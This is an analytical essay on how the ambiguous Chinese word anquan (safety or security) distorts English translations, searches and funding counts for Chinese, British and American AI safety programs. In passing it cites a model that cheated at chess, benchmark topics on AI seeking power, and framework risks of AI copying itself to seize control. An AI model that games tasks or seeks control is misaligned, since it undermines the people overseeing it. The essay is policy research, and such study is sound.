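*Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese bodies that foreign AI safety institutes might work with, describes the benchmark in detail. CAICT built it with the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry group that CAICT leads. The benchmark has 400,000 questions in Chinese covering text, images and video. CAICT published the first results in April 2024, after putting 7,343 questions from 12 categories to seven Chinese models and Meta's Llama 2.

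| Purpose | Categories in the first round |
|---|---|
| Accident prevention | Psychological pressure; anti-human tendencies (?); ethnic, religious and gender bias (?) |
| System protection | Personal information (?); corporate secrets (?) |
| Content control | Pornography; violence; public order and morality; intellectual property; dangerous chemicals (?) |
| State protection | None |

Accident prevention accounts for 2 of the 12 categories (17 percent) if bias is excluded and 5 (42 percent) if it is included. The same calculation for TC260's standard on generative AI gave 10 and 39 percent. The two documents cover a similar mix of subjects, at least by number of categories, although CAICT calls its test "safety" and TC260 calls its standard "security".

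None of these 12 categories was political, but by August 2024 one of the benchmark's three main groups, "bottom lines and red lines", consisted of politically sensitive and illegal content. CAICT had earlier called this group 内容安全, "content anquan".

Each model received two scores. The responsibility score is the share of questions it answered accurately and appropriately. The safety score, 安全评分, also counts refusals, so anquan here means only that the model didn't give a bad answer. If a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions well, refuses 300 and answers 100 badly, it scores 60 percent for responsibility and 90 percent for safety. A model that refused every question would score zero for responsibility and 100 percent for safety.

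Two topics seem closer to the fear of losing control of AI. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* translates them as "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity". *Chinese AISI Counterparts* translates the first as "appeals for rights", the meaning of the printed Chinese, 权利诉求. But 权利 (rights) and 权力 (power) are both pronounced *quánlì*, and CAICT's chart has two other apparent typing errors, so CAICT may have meant power. A model that seeks power is a standard example of an AI system that people might not be able to stop. A model asking for legal rights is a different problem. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* prefers "rights" because Chinese legal scholars have used the same phrase for AI systems that claim rights.

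Neither translation makes clear what CAICT wanted to measure. It may have been looking for hidden goals in a model, which is clearly accident prevention, or it may just have wanted chatbots not to talk as if they had wishes, which is less clearly so.

### From hallucination to smartphones

In the last quarter of 2024, CAICT tested seven language models and nine models that also handle images against attacks such as prompt injection. Its next update, on 8 May 2025, covered only hallucination, a model's tendency to state falsehoods as facts. Ding concluded that the benchmark was shrinking, but withdrew this in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* after finding detailed July 2025 tests of coding models.

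The coding tests covered 15 open models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. CAICT rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". According to Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts. CAICT also checked for faulty code, which falls under accident prevention. The attack code is harder to classify because it belongs to the disputed category of malicious use.

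For 2026, CAICT invited companies to register for tests in June and July, with certificates and published results to follow. Ding lists five categories and translates anquan as "safety/security" in all of them.

| Category | Example | Likely purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Coding models | Accident prevention or system protection |
| Platform | Trustworthiness of platforms for developing large models | System protection (?) |
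| Application | AI smartphones | System protection (?) |
| AI-empowered | Automated tests involving AI agents | System protection (?), with AI as the guard |
| Infrastructure | "AI coding autonomy rate" | State protection (?) |

The fourth category continues the white paper's idea of AI as a guard. In the fifth, "autonomy" is as ambiguous as anquan. It could mean code that AI writes without human help, but if the Chinese word is 自主 (the "independent" in "independent and controllable"), it more likely means code that a company wrote itself.

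### The reports of 2025

CAICT issued two reports on AI anquan within about two months. Concordia AI calls the first, from November 2025, a report on "AI safety", while Ding calls it the "AI Safety/Security Research Report". It includes the coding results and a scheme for setting priorities that ranks loss of control and self-aware AI "medium-low", because they would be very severe but are unlikely soon. The report is not mainly about loss of control, though an English reader might expect that of a report on "AI safety". According to Concordia AI, CAICT also observes that foreign tests emphasize frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

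One finding in this report justifies the slash. Researchers at Peking University found that a short question about the distance between two paths in a tree made DeepSeek's R1 model reason endlessly. Random garbled characters could do the same. The same repair fixes the defect whether a student triggers it accidentally by asking the question or an attacker triggers it deliberately by sending garbled text thousands of times to tie up the service.

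The second report, CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), is the one in the first table. In the preface, the institute contrasts AI anquan with traditional network anquan and data anquan, writing that the risks of AI take more complex and varied forms, defenses are still experimental, testing is harder and older management methods don't fit. This is good evidence that "anquan" in the title doesn't mean cybersecurity. The website taibo.cn's *China Academy of Information and Communications Technology releases Research Report* (2026) nevertheless has "Security Governance" in its English title and "endogenous safety" in its text.

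ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* summarizes the contents. The next table compares them with the earlier work, using the full benchmark as of August 2024.

| Purpose | White paper, 2018 | Benchmark, August 2024 | Governance report, in Ding's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident prevention | Defective and unexplainable algorithms; biased training data (?); injury to people | Mental and physical health; bias (?); appeals for rights or power (?); anti-human inclinations (?) | Failures of value alignment; hallucination; a model that cheated at chess (?) |
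| System protection | Weak points and backdoors; tampering with data; privacy; AI for network defense and data management | Privacy (?); corporate secrets (?); prompt injection and jailbreaks | Jailbreaks; a list of ten vulnerabilities in language models; criminal hacking tools built on open models (?) |
| Content control | Content of smart products (?) | Political and illegal content; public order and morality; insults and hatred (?) | Low-quality AI-generated posts (?) |
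| State protection | Military and political risks; monitoring of public opinion; censorship of online posts (?); dependence on foreign chips | None | None |
| None of the four | Unemployment; financial risk control; "smart security" (?) | None | None |

In 2018 CAICT wrote about almost everything that AI might endanger or protect, including jobs, the armed forces and the supply of chips. By 2024 it was mostly testing the output of large models, and by 2025 it covered alignment failures separately. But system protection and some accident prevention appear in all three columns, so the English titles suggest a sharper break than the contents do. CAICT may not have dropped state protection either, since a benchmark for chatbots has little reason to cover chips.

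CAICT's Chinese titles vary as well. Its 2023 blue paper on governing large models, *大模型治理蓝皮报告*, doesn't have anquan in its title, but it warns that people could lose control of AI systems more intelligent than they are. CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024) has "risk governance" in its main title and anquan only in its subtitle. A search for AI anquan in main titles would miss both reports.

### Four ways to translate the word

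DigiChina and CSET usually choose one English word by context. The reader gets normal English and benefits from the judgment of someone who has read the whole document. But the translation looks more certain than it is, because the reader can't tell an easy choice from a difficult one unless the translator adds a note. Concordia AI chooses item by item. In a list of TC260's priorities for 2026, *AI Safety in China* uses "AI application security" alongside "agent safety" and "AI safety guardrails". Each phrase sounds natural, but a search for "AI safety" would find only the third.

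Ding's "safety/security" shows that the Chinese word could mean either, but it treats every case as equally doubtful. A reader of "AI smartphone safety/security" can't tell whether the test concerns overheating batteries, stolen data or the answers of the phone's assistant, though someone who had read the test could probably say. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* uses both words in translated titles, partly to save time. In its main text it chooses one, with a comment where the choice matters.

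The slash also affects searches. Most search engines ignore punctuation, so they treat "AI safety/security" as three words in a row. An exact-phrase search for "AI safety" finds it, but one for "AI security" doesn't, because "safety" comes between "AI" and "security". Ding's translation, which was meant to favor neither word, is therefore easier to find for people interested in safety.

Leaving anquan untranslated avoids this bias and lets a writer discuss the word before deciding what it means. Ding does this with the name of a Chinese cybersecurity site, *anquan neican*. But anquan means nothing to most English readers until someone explains it. Searches for "safety" or "security" miss it, and a search for "anquan" finds only the few writers who use the word, some of whom spell it *ānquán*.

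The last convention is to adopt the issuer's own English. This makes a document easy to match with its official versions and with other people's citations, and the translator doesn't have to guess. However, issuers choose English words for their own reasons, and CAICT's choices vary:

- "safety" in the name of the benchmark;
- "safety" again in Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Chinese SafetyQA*, a test of factual accuracy with two CAICT co-authors;
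- "security and safety" in the English title of 中国人工智能安全承诺框架, a set of company commitments that CAICT led, which ChinaAET (2025) prints in both languages;
- "security" in a news item by CAICT (2026) on standards for AI terminals.

An analyst who followed CAICT's English wording would have to file these documents under different headings. The benchmark and the company commitments both deal with the behavior of AI models, but the title of the commitments doesn't contain the exact phrase "artificial intelligence safety".

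### The 2019 white paper on standards

TC260's 2019 white paper on AI anquan standards, 人工智能安全标准化白皮书, is a good test of these conventions because two careful organizations translated it differently. CSET calls it the "Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper", and its translator uses "security" wherever the choice is debatable. Concordia AI's 2023 report on AI safety in China calls it a white paper on "AI safety/security".

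TC260 says in the preface that its main concern is the anquan of AI itself, and mentions risks to national security, ethics, cybersecurity, personal safety and privacy. Concordia AI found that TC260 also worried, later in the document, that unexpected behavior could make algorithms even harder to understand and that autonomous algorithms might improve themselves. Few researchers today would call self-improving AI a security problem in the technical sense.

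CSET's "security" fits a cybersecurity committee and much of the paper. But a default translation hides the debatable cases, which are the ones that matter to someone counting safety work. The slash in Concordia AI's version gives the reader a reason to look further, though the description of the contents, not the slash, revealed the passage on self-improvement.

The default also distorts comparisons over time. CSET translated TC260's 2024 requirements for generative AI as "safety" requirements, so CSET's titles suggest that the committee moved from security in 2019 to safety in 2024. The contents moved the other way on self-improvement, which the 2019 "security" paper discusses but the final version of the "safety" standard, from 2025, does not.

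A search for the exact phrase "AI safety" finds Concordia AI's description but not CSET's title. It can also miss CSET's summary, which refers to "AI security and safety standards". Adding the phrase "AI security" would find the summary but not the title, which spells out "artificial intelligence".

### One grant title, five English versions

A grant can also appear under different English names. The next table shows which exact-phrase searches would find a grant with the invented title 人工智能安全关键技术研究, "Research on key technologies for AI anquan", if the search engine ignores punctuation. The first convention gives two results because translators may choose different English words. The result for the last convention assumes that the funder uses the same English as CAICT's commitments, with "artificial intelligence" shortened to "AI".

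| Convention | English title | "AI safety" | "AI security" | "anquan" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word by context | Research on key technologies for AI safety | Found | Missed | Missed |
| One word by context | Research on key technologies for AI security | Missed | Found | Missed |
| Both words | Research on key technologies for AI safety/security | Found | Missed | Missed |
| Untranslated | Research on key technologies for AI anquan | Missed | Missed | Found |
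| Issuer's English | Research on key technologies for AI security and safety | Missed | Found | Missed |

No single search finds all five versions. An analyst who adds up the results for "AI safety" counts the grant under two versions and misses it under the other three. If the versions spelled out "artificial intelligence", the first two searches would fail in every row.

A broader search can match titles that contain "AI" or "artificial intelligence" anywhere, together with "safety", "security" or "anquan". It finds all five versions, but also many ordinary cybersecurity projects. It still misses grants whose titles name a kind of AI instead, such as NSFC's direction on aligning large models with values and anquan (大模型的价值观和安全对齐策略研究), where 大模型 means only "large model".

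If a database keeps the original Chinese titles, an analyst can search them and get results that don't depend on the translator's choice of English words. A search for 人工智能安全 finds the invented grant, while NSFC's alignment topic requires searching for 大模型 and 安全 as separate terms. Neither search shows what the researchers study.

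## The search for China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes

Britain and the United States set up government AI safety institutes (AISIs) in late 2023, and other countries followed, but China had not done so by October 2024. In *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, looked for the closest Chinese equivalents. They wanted foreign institutes to know whom to contact in China and what to talk about. They couldn't work this out from the word anquan in a body's name, so they had to compare what each body did.

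### Searching by name and by work

Elmgren and Guest started by searching Google and the Chinese search engine Sogou for two Chinese versions of "AI Safety Institute", 人工智能安全研究所 and 人工智能安全研究院. The two differ only in the last character, and both endings mean "institute".

They also searched for activities by combining 人工智能安全 with five Chinese words for testing and evaluation, the word for standards, and terms for international cooperation and diplomacy. They repeated these searches on Chinese government websites, and went through English-language work on Chinese AI policy by Concordia AI, Sheehan and the legal scholar Angela Zhang.

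To be listed, a body needed close ties to the government and had to do at least one of the main jobs of the British and American institutes: technical research (including safety evaluations), standards, or cooperation at home and abroad. If this was only a small part of its work, a single paper or announcement wasn't enough. Elmgren and Guest left out bodies that only pay for research, such as NSFC, which they compare to the National Science Foundation in the United States. Their list can therefore help an analyst find out who does the work, but not how much money the state provides.

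Elmgren and Guest also set out to specify what kind of "AI safety" work each institution does. In their note on terminology, they warn about a second ambiguous term, 通用人工智能, which can mean general-purpose AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually a far more advanced system. Because 安全 (anquan) can mean safety or security, a Chinese project on 通用人工智能安全 could have four different English titles.

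Wen Gao's 2021 paper on the dangers of self-improving AI shows why the rule is useful. "Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence", as it is titled in English, was co-written by Huang Tiejun, the dean of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). Despite "Security" in the title, the paper is about preventing accidents in which people lose control of AI. For example, a system told to make people smile might stimulate their facial muscles instead of making them happy. A very capable system might obey people only until they could no longer switch it off.

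### The five most promising institutions

The five institutions that Elmgren and Guest found most promising do different kinds of work.

| Institution | Recommended for | Examples of its work |
|---|---|---|
| CAICT | Evaluations | Tests of model outputs for bias, violence and other problems |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Research, evaluations and international cooperation | SALAD-Bench, a test that covers toxic content, manipulation, and help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons |
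| TC260 | Standards | A voluntary framework for managing AI risks |
| Institute for AI International Governance, Tsinghua University | International cooperation | Policy research and a forum for Chinese and foreign experts |
| BAAI | International cooperation | Conference sessions on AI safety and a dialogue between Chinese and Western scientists |

Of the five institutions, only TC260 has anquan in its Chinese name, as part of the word for cybersecurity, so a search for anquan in institution names would have missed the other four. In 2024, Beijing and Shanghai both set up bodies with AI anquan in their names, but there was little work from them to assess. The Beijing body calls itself an "Institute" in English and shortens its name to Beijing-AISI, but its Chinese name is closer to "Laboratory", so a search for either of the two Chinese versions of "AI Safety Institute" would miss it.

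An important institution may be a poor counterpart. If China ever blocked a model because it could copy itself or help someone make a biological weapon, the Cyberspace Administration would probably make the decision. Elmgren and Guest still consider it an undesirable partner for the British and American institutes because it is China's main online censorship office. They have similar doubts about Peng Cheng Lab in Shenzhen, which Wen Gao directs, because of its close links to the Chinese military.

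### What FlagEval tests

BAAI also runs FlagEval, a test platform for large models that mainly measures abilities such as understanding and reasoning. One part of it, "Safety and values", has 17 categories. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* reproduces BAAI's descriptions of these categories, and the next table sorts the categories by purpose. The table adds a label for the disputed category of misuse prevention, meaning work to stop people from using AI to do harm.

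| Purpose | Categories | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Content control | National image; homeland security; economic security; social security; ideological security; cultural security; political security; social morality; family virtues; personal integrity; professional ethics | 11 |
| Content control or prevention of misuse | Cyber security; crimes and illegal activities | 2 |
| Accident prevention | Physical harm; discrimination (?); ethical dilemmas (?) | 3 |
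| System protection | Privacy and property (?) | 1 |
| State protection | None | 0 |

To do well on national image, a model must avoid negative comments and "groundless accusations" about China. Under political security, it must not slander the Communist Party or its leaders, and under family virtues, it should promote thrift and marital harmony. The list also includes refusing to help with cyberattacks, theft and fraud, which the British and American institutes would consider relevant to their work.

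Seven of the Chinese category names contain anquan. BAAI translates it as "security" in all seven, although the English heading above them uses "safety". Six of these categories cover political, economic or social content, and the seventh covers cyber security. The categories on physical harm, discrimination and privacy don't have anquan in their names. The word is therefore a poor indicator of accident prevention within FlagEval. The English can also be misleading, since "social security" (社会安全) here means content that stirs up social conflict, not pensions.

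As of October 2024, FlagEval did not test whether a model could cause harm on its own or escape human control, for instance by copying itself to servers outside the developer's reach. The British institute was developing such tests.

Counting the whole platform as "AI safety" in a funding comparison would therefore be a serious error. Suppose, with invented figures, that FlagEval costs 68 million yuan and that BAAI spends a quarter of this on "Safety and values", divided equally among the 17 categories.

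| What the analyst counts as AI safety | Amount (million yuan) |
|---|---|
| The whole platform | 68 |
| Everything under "Safety and values" | 17 |
| Physical harm, discrimination, ethical dilemmas, cyber security, crime and privacy | 6 |
| Physical harm, discrimination and ethical dilemmas | 3 |
| Physical harm only | 1 |

If a British program spent the equivalent of 6 million yuan on the same six subjects, the two countries' spending on them would be equal. But an analyst who counted all of FlagEval's funding would report that China spent more than 11 times as much.

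### An association with two names

China announced something closer to a national counterpart in February 2025, at an event alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. In English it is called the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), but its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network".

Singer, Elmgren and Guest suggest in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025) that the word order of the English name may be meant to emphasize safety to foreigners, while development remains the main concern at home. They also think the word "association" may help avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) points out that balancing development and security is one of Xi Jinping's main messages, so it isn't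 surprising that the name includes both.

The organizers handed out a document in Chinese and English at the launch, and Singer and colleagues reprint part of it. The English mostly translates anquan as "safety", but the paragraph on technical safeguards also uses "AI security research networks" and "security research", though the subject doesn't appear to change. In the introduction, the Chinese text describes countries' willingness to cooperate on AI development and on anquan governance (人工智能发展和安全治理). The English has only "AI safety and governance", which makes development less prominent than in the Chinese, as the English version of the association's name also does.

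The document calls for scientific agreement on red lines and for early warning about AI systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". It also proposes cooperation against false information and against the use of AI by terrorists and organized crime. Most of these measures aim to prevent accidents and misuse, although a campaign against false information could also involve content control.

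The association is a coalition of eight existing institutions. Its members include CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, BAAI and Tsinghua University, which are all of the bodies recommended in October 2024 except TC260. Singer and colleagues were most surprised to see the China Center for Information Industry Development, a body under the industry ministry that works with the semiconductor and military industries and has little connection to AI safety. They suggest it may provide administrative support or represent the development side.

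The association's main function is to represent China in talks with foreign institutes. Some members test models, but Singer and colleagues found few signs that the association would do so itself. The AI Frontiers commentary *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai as an opportunity for the association to meet foreign counterparts. At the 2026 conference, the association organized a private discussion on evaluating and setting standards for frontier AI, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026).

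Less is known about the association's funding. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, wrote that it was "established with government support". Concordia AI noted soon after the launch that no government representative had yet publicly endorsed it. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues could find no separate staff, research teams or budget. By comparison, the British institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff.

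An analyst should leave the association's budget blank instead of entering zero, because the budget is unknown and may not be zero. Adding up the members' budgets would be worse, because it would count Tsinghua University's entire budget as AI safety funding, along with spending on services to chip makers and the military industry.

### Britain and the United States drop "Safety"

Three days after the launch event in Paris, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement of 14 February 2025, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, says the new name reflects a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

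People disagreed about how much had changed. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said in the announcement that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. The Center for AI Policy worried about a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus". The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in a database of national AI policies, instead attributes the new name to a broader mandate covering both safety and security. The entry dates the change to January 2025, a few weeks too early.

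Kyle's letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later is better evidence of what the institute would do. Kyle (2025) writes that risks may come not only from people who misuse AI models but "from the models themselves", and that the country must not ignore them. Accident prevention therefore stayed within the institute's remit under a "security" name. The institute stopped focusing on bias research, but Kyle's department continued to support that research through other programs, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge. An analyst who counts bias as a safety problem would have to look for some of the funding in a program with neither "safety" nor "security" in its name.

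The AI Security Institute currently describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, which avoids the problem of labelling the work as either safety or security.

The American government made a larger change. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), from 3 June, announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its tasks include:

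- testing AI for capabilities that threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons (prevention of misuse);
- improving the security of AI systems and looking for backdoors in those of adversaries (system protection);
- assessing international competition in AI and working for American dominance of technical standards (state protection).

The announcement doesn't mention accidents or loss of control. That doesn't prove the center stopped working on them, and Singer and colleagues write that it kept many of the old institute's core functions. But an analyst who had only the announcement would have no reason to classify the center under accident prevention.

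### The same names in Chinese, Japanese and Korean

The British institute's change of name is lost in a literal Chinese translation, because 人工智能安全研究所 is correct for both "AI Safety Institute" and "AI Security Institute". A Chinese writer reporting the new name has to add the English words or choose a different word for security. The launch document in Paris called the foreign institutes 安全研究所, a phrase that would have needed no change when the British institute was renamed three days later.

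A literal translation does show the American change, because the new name, 人工智能标准与创新中心, doesn't contain anquan. A Chinese analyst who searches for anquan would still find the British institute but miss the American one, while an English speaker who searches for "safety" would miss both.

English names used on the Chinese side can also suggest a policy that doesn't exist. According to DigiChina, CnAISDA's website described its foreign counterparts as "AI security research institutions". DigiChina published this on 6 February 2025, eight days before Britain renamed its institute, when those counterparts still had "safety" in their names. The wording is probably just one translator's choice for anquan.

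Japanese and Korean writers can separate the two senses more easily. The Japanese word 安全 (*anzen*) has the same characters as anquan and usually means safety. For computer security, Japanese speakers generally use セキュリティ, borrowed from English, and for national security 安全保障 (*anzen hoshō*). Japan called its institute AIセーフティ・インスティテュート, which spells out the English words "safety institute" in Japanese script and is unlikely to be read as "security".

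The Korean word 안전 (*anjeon*) comes from the same characters as anquan, but Korean has separate words for information security, 보안 (*boan*), and national security, 안보 (*anbo*). South Korea's institute is called 인공지능안전연구소, which matches the Chinese 人工智能安全研究所 almost exactly, part by part. A Korean reader will still normally understand the name to mean "safety", because a security institute would have *boan* in its name.

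An analyst searching for Korean or Japanese safety grants is therefore less likely to collect cybersecurity projects. The names still don't show what a grant pays for, since a Korean project on *anjeon* might study loss of control, biased answers or the use of AI to prevent factory accidents.

### Four countries in one table

The next table classifies programs in Britain, the United States, Japan and China by official English name and then by purpose. The last column shows what happens to each entry when an analyst counts programs that work on accident prevention instead of those with "safety" in the name.

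| Country | Program | Word in the English name | Purpose | Change in the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | AI Security Institute | Security | Prevention of misuse; accident prevention | Moves in |
| Britain | Fairness Innovation Challenge | Neither | Accident prevention (?) | Moves in if bias counts |
| United States | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Neither | Prevention of misuse; system protection; state protection | Stays out |
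| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Safety | Accident prevention (?); prevention of misuse (?) | Stays in |
| China | China AI Safety and Development Association | Safety | Accident prevention and prevention of misuse, mainly through talks | Stays in |
| China | FlagEval's "Safety and values" tests | Safety | Mostly content control | Moves out, except for 1 to 3 of 17 categories |

The Japanese entry has question marks because it relies on a general description. Elmgren and Guest report that earlier research grouped Japan's institute with the British and American ones as technical bodies focused on safety evaluations. The institute therefore likely works on accident prevention, but a careful count would need its list of projects. An analyst who also counted misuse prevention would include the American entry.

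Counted by name, China has two AI safety programs, Japan has one, and Britain and the United States have none. In January 2025, the same method would have found one in each country. Since then, Britain and the United States have renamed their institutes, and China has gained a coalition, launched in Paris, that has no known budget. An analyst who saw only the counts could conclude that China had overtaken Britain and the United States within six months.

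Counting by purpose gives Britain at least one program and leaves China with the association and a small part of FlagEval. If the British institute still had its original budget of £50 million a year, an analyst who counted by name would have stopped recording any of it as AI safety on 14 February 2025, when the name changed. An analyst who counted by purpose could include all £50 million in a high total that covers prevention of misuse. For a low total, limited to accident prevention, the analyst would need to know how the institute divides its budget among its teams.

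## Chinese attempts to separate the meanings

Chinese authors also divide up AI anquan. TC260 and the cybersecurity researcher Fang Binxing keep the word and sort the risks under it into classes. Xingyu Zhao instead proposes keeping anquan for safety and using anbao (安保), which already means protective security in diplomacy, for security.

### Risks in the technology and risks from its use

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) sorts 26 risks into two classes of 13. "Inherent" risks arise in models and algorithms, in data, or in the software and computers that AI runs on. Risks "in AI applications" arise when people use AI, and TC260 divides them into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks.

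The next table shows whether accidents are among the inherent risks, and misuse and politics among the applications, as a reader might expect. It includes prevention of misuse. A question mark again means the classification is doubtful.

| Purpose | Inherent risks | Risks in applications |
|---|---|---|
| Accident prevention | Unreliable output; poor explainability (?); bias (?); badly labeled training data (?) | AI becoming uncontrollable; discriminatory treatment of people (?) |
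| Accident prevention or system protection | Weak robustness | Failures in traffic, medicine, energy and other services |
| System protection | Theft and tampering; adversarial attacks; data leaks; flaws and backdoors; attacks on computing infrastructure; illegal collection of data (?) | Flaws passed on when developers reuse a model; secrets that staff type into a chatbot (?) |
| Prevention of misuse | None | Cyberattacks; crime; nuclear, biological and chemical weapons; deception and fake identities (?) |
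| Content control or system protection | Improper or poisoned training data | None |
| Content control or state protection | None | Harmful content; "cognitive warfare" |
| State protection | Interrupted supplies of chips, software and tools | None |
| None of the four | None | "Information cocoons" (feeds that show people only what they already like); disruption of the traditional social order |

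The expectation is wrong, because some inherent risks are not accidents and some possible accidents are listed elsewhere. TC260 counts foreign export restrictions on chips as an inherent risk of AI, although another government causes the shortage. It lists the risk that AI might copy itself and try to seize control from humans under the ethics of applications, next to changing views on employment and fertility. An analyst who took "inherent" to mean accident prevention would be right about at most five of the 13 risks and would miss three of the eight that may concern accidents.

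Some entries cover both safety and security. The entry on training data includes both illegal or harmful material that developers collect and false data that attackers insert. Weak robustness may appear in a changing environment or under "malicious interference".

TC260's countermeasures cross the classes too. It advises developers to keep information on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training data. It lists this under data risks, which it classes as inherent, but it classes the risk that someone uses AI to build such a weapon as an application risk. A grant for such a filter would be "inherent" by its method and "application" by its aim. TC260 also wants more research on detecting AI-generated content, as a defense against cognitive warfare. A detector built for that purpose could expose a fraudster's fake video as well as a foreign political campaign.

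The document's English names vary as much as those of CAICT's reports. TC260 uses "Safety" in the title but calls one section "Safety and security risks". The Chinese government's English website, gov.cn, describes the framework as progress in "the security governance of AI". The consultancy Asia Growth Partners keeps "Safety" in the title of its translation but writes "AI Security Governance" in the first heading.

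### A third class in 2025

TC260 and China's computer emergency response center released version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. It covers nearly thirty risks and isn't binding (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the main change in the classification is a third class for "derivative" risks, meaning the wider effects of AI on society and the environment. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* attributes all three classes to the first version, but TC260's 2024 text of that version has only two.

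*Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes from the new version, whose derivative risks include falling demand for labor, heavy use of electricity, land and water, emotional dependence on humanlike products, and the possibility that AI becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control. Most of this class therefore falls under none of the four purposes, but the last risk matters most to many people who work on accident prevention. A funder who used "derivative" as a label would group a study of runaway AI with one on water use in data centers.

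Even "loss of control" has two meanings in version 2.0. One of the real-world risks Jiang lists is loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, in which terrorists get information that governments want to restrict. The AI system may do exactly what its user asks, so research against this risk counts as misuse prevention. An analyst who searches grant titles for "loss of control" to find work on accident prevention would wrongly include this research.

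Version 2.0 also has five risk levels, from "low" to "extremely serious". According to SESEC, the level depends on where people use an AI system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. None of these factors shows what kind of harm the system could cause. A chatbot with 100 million users might get a high risk level because of its medical advice or because of its influence on public opinion.

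These headings may still appear in Chinese program guides, because TC260 turns its frameworks into standards quickly. Sheehan and Singer report that TC260 published a draft plan of AI standards four months after version 1.0 and, ten days after version 2.0, invited organizations to help write a standard on risk grading. But the classes aren't stable. Concordia AI reported on version 3.0, the third version in about two years, in September 2026, so a database that used TC260's headings would have to record the version with each entry.

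### Endogenous anquan

Fang Binxing of Guangzhou University co-authored a similar scheme for large language models, set out in Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究* ("Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance"). The researchers call risks that come from complexity inside the model 内生安全 ("endogenous anquan") and risks that come from interaction with the outside world 应用安全 ("application anquan"). AI and human experts together describe real incidents on standard "risk label cards". The researchers then grade the risks as high, medium or low with a modified version of DREAD, a scoring method from software security.

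A funder could adapt the cards to grants, but the two classes don't separate the purposes. Complexity inside a model can make it state falsehoods or help an attacker hide a backdoor. Interaction with the outside world includes a patient following bad medical advice, a hacker sending a malicious prompt, and a student asking about a banned subject.

Gui (2024), in *人工智能内生安全治理及发展趋势研究*, a paper on endogenous AI anquan, counts application characteristics as endogenous, while Jia and colleagues put application in a class of its own. Gui's abstract also lists 安全性, the property of being anquan, alongside stability and transparency as one of several abilities that AI anquan governance should strengthen, so it uses anquan for both the whole subject and one part of it. The paper's English title uses "Safety" and has no word for "endogenous", but its English abstract uses "endogenous security characteristics".

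Both schemes sort risks from AI and risks to AI, so neither has a class for AI that protects something else, a class that CAICT's 2018 white paper included. Adding it gives three roles for AI: protecting something else, having weaknesses of its own, and harming others. The next table gives an invented project for each combination of role and purpose.

| Role of AI | Accident prevention | System protection | Content control | State protection |
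|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard | A model that watches AI agents for dangerous actions | Software that detects intruders in an AI data center | A model that screens a chatbot's answers | Software that monitors public opinion |
| System with weaknesses | Failure to recognize road signs in snow | Hidden backdoors in a model | Banned material in training data | Dependence on foreign chips |
| Source of harm | A robot that injures workers | AI agents that break into networks | Banned answers that reach the public | AI-made propaganda from abroad |

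Every cell has an example, so knowing the role of AI in a project is not enough to be certain of the project's purpose. The Chinese classes describe that role, but a funding analyst needs to know the purpose. The classes could be a useful extra column in a database, next to a column for purpose.

### A second word for security

Zhao published the case for a new word in May 2026. 安全 (anquan) would continue to mean safety, 安保 (anbao) would mean security as a field or practice, and 安保性 would mean security as a property. "AI safety" would stay 人工智能安全, and "AI security" would become 人工智能安保. Zhao begins with the renaming of the British AI institute, which is not visible in a literal Chinese translation. With anbao, the name would change from 人工智能安全研究所 to 人工智能安保研究所.

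Zhao complains that Chinese engineers have to explain the difference again each time, so it seldom gets into titles, keywords, course outlines or requirement forms. Zhao doesn't claim that they are unaware of the difference. The complaint relies on Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, who studied how the categories in an organization's routines influence what its members record and overlook.

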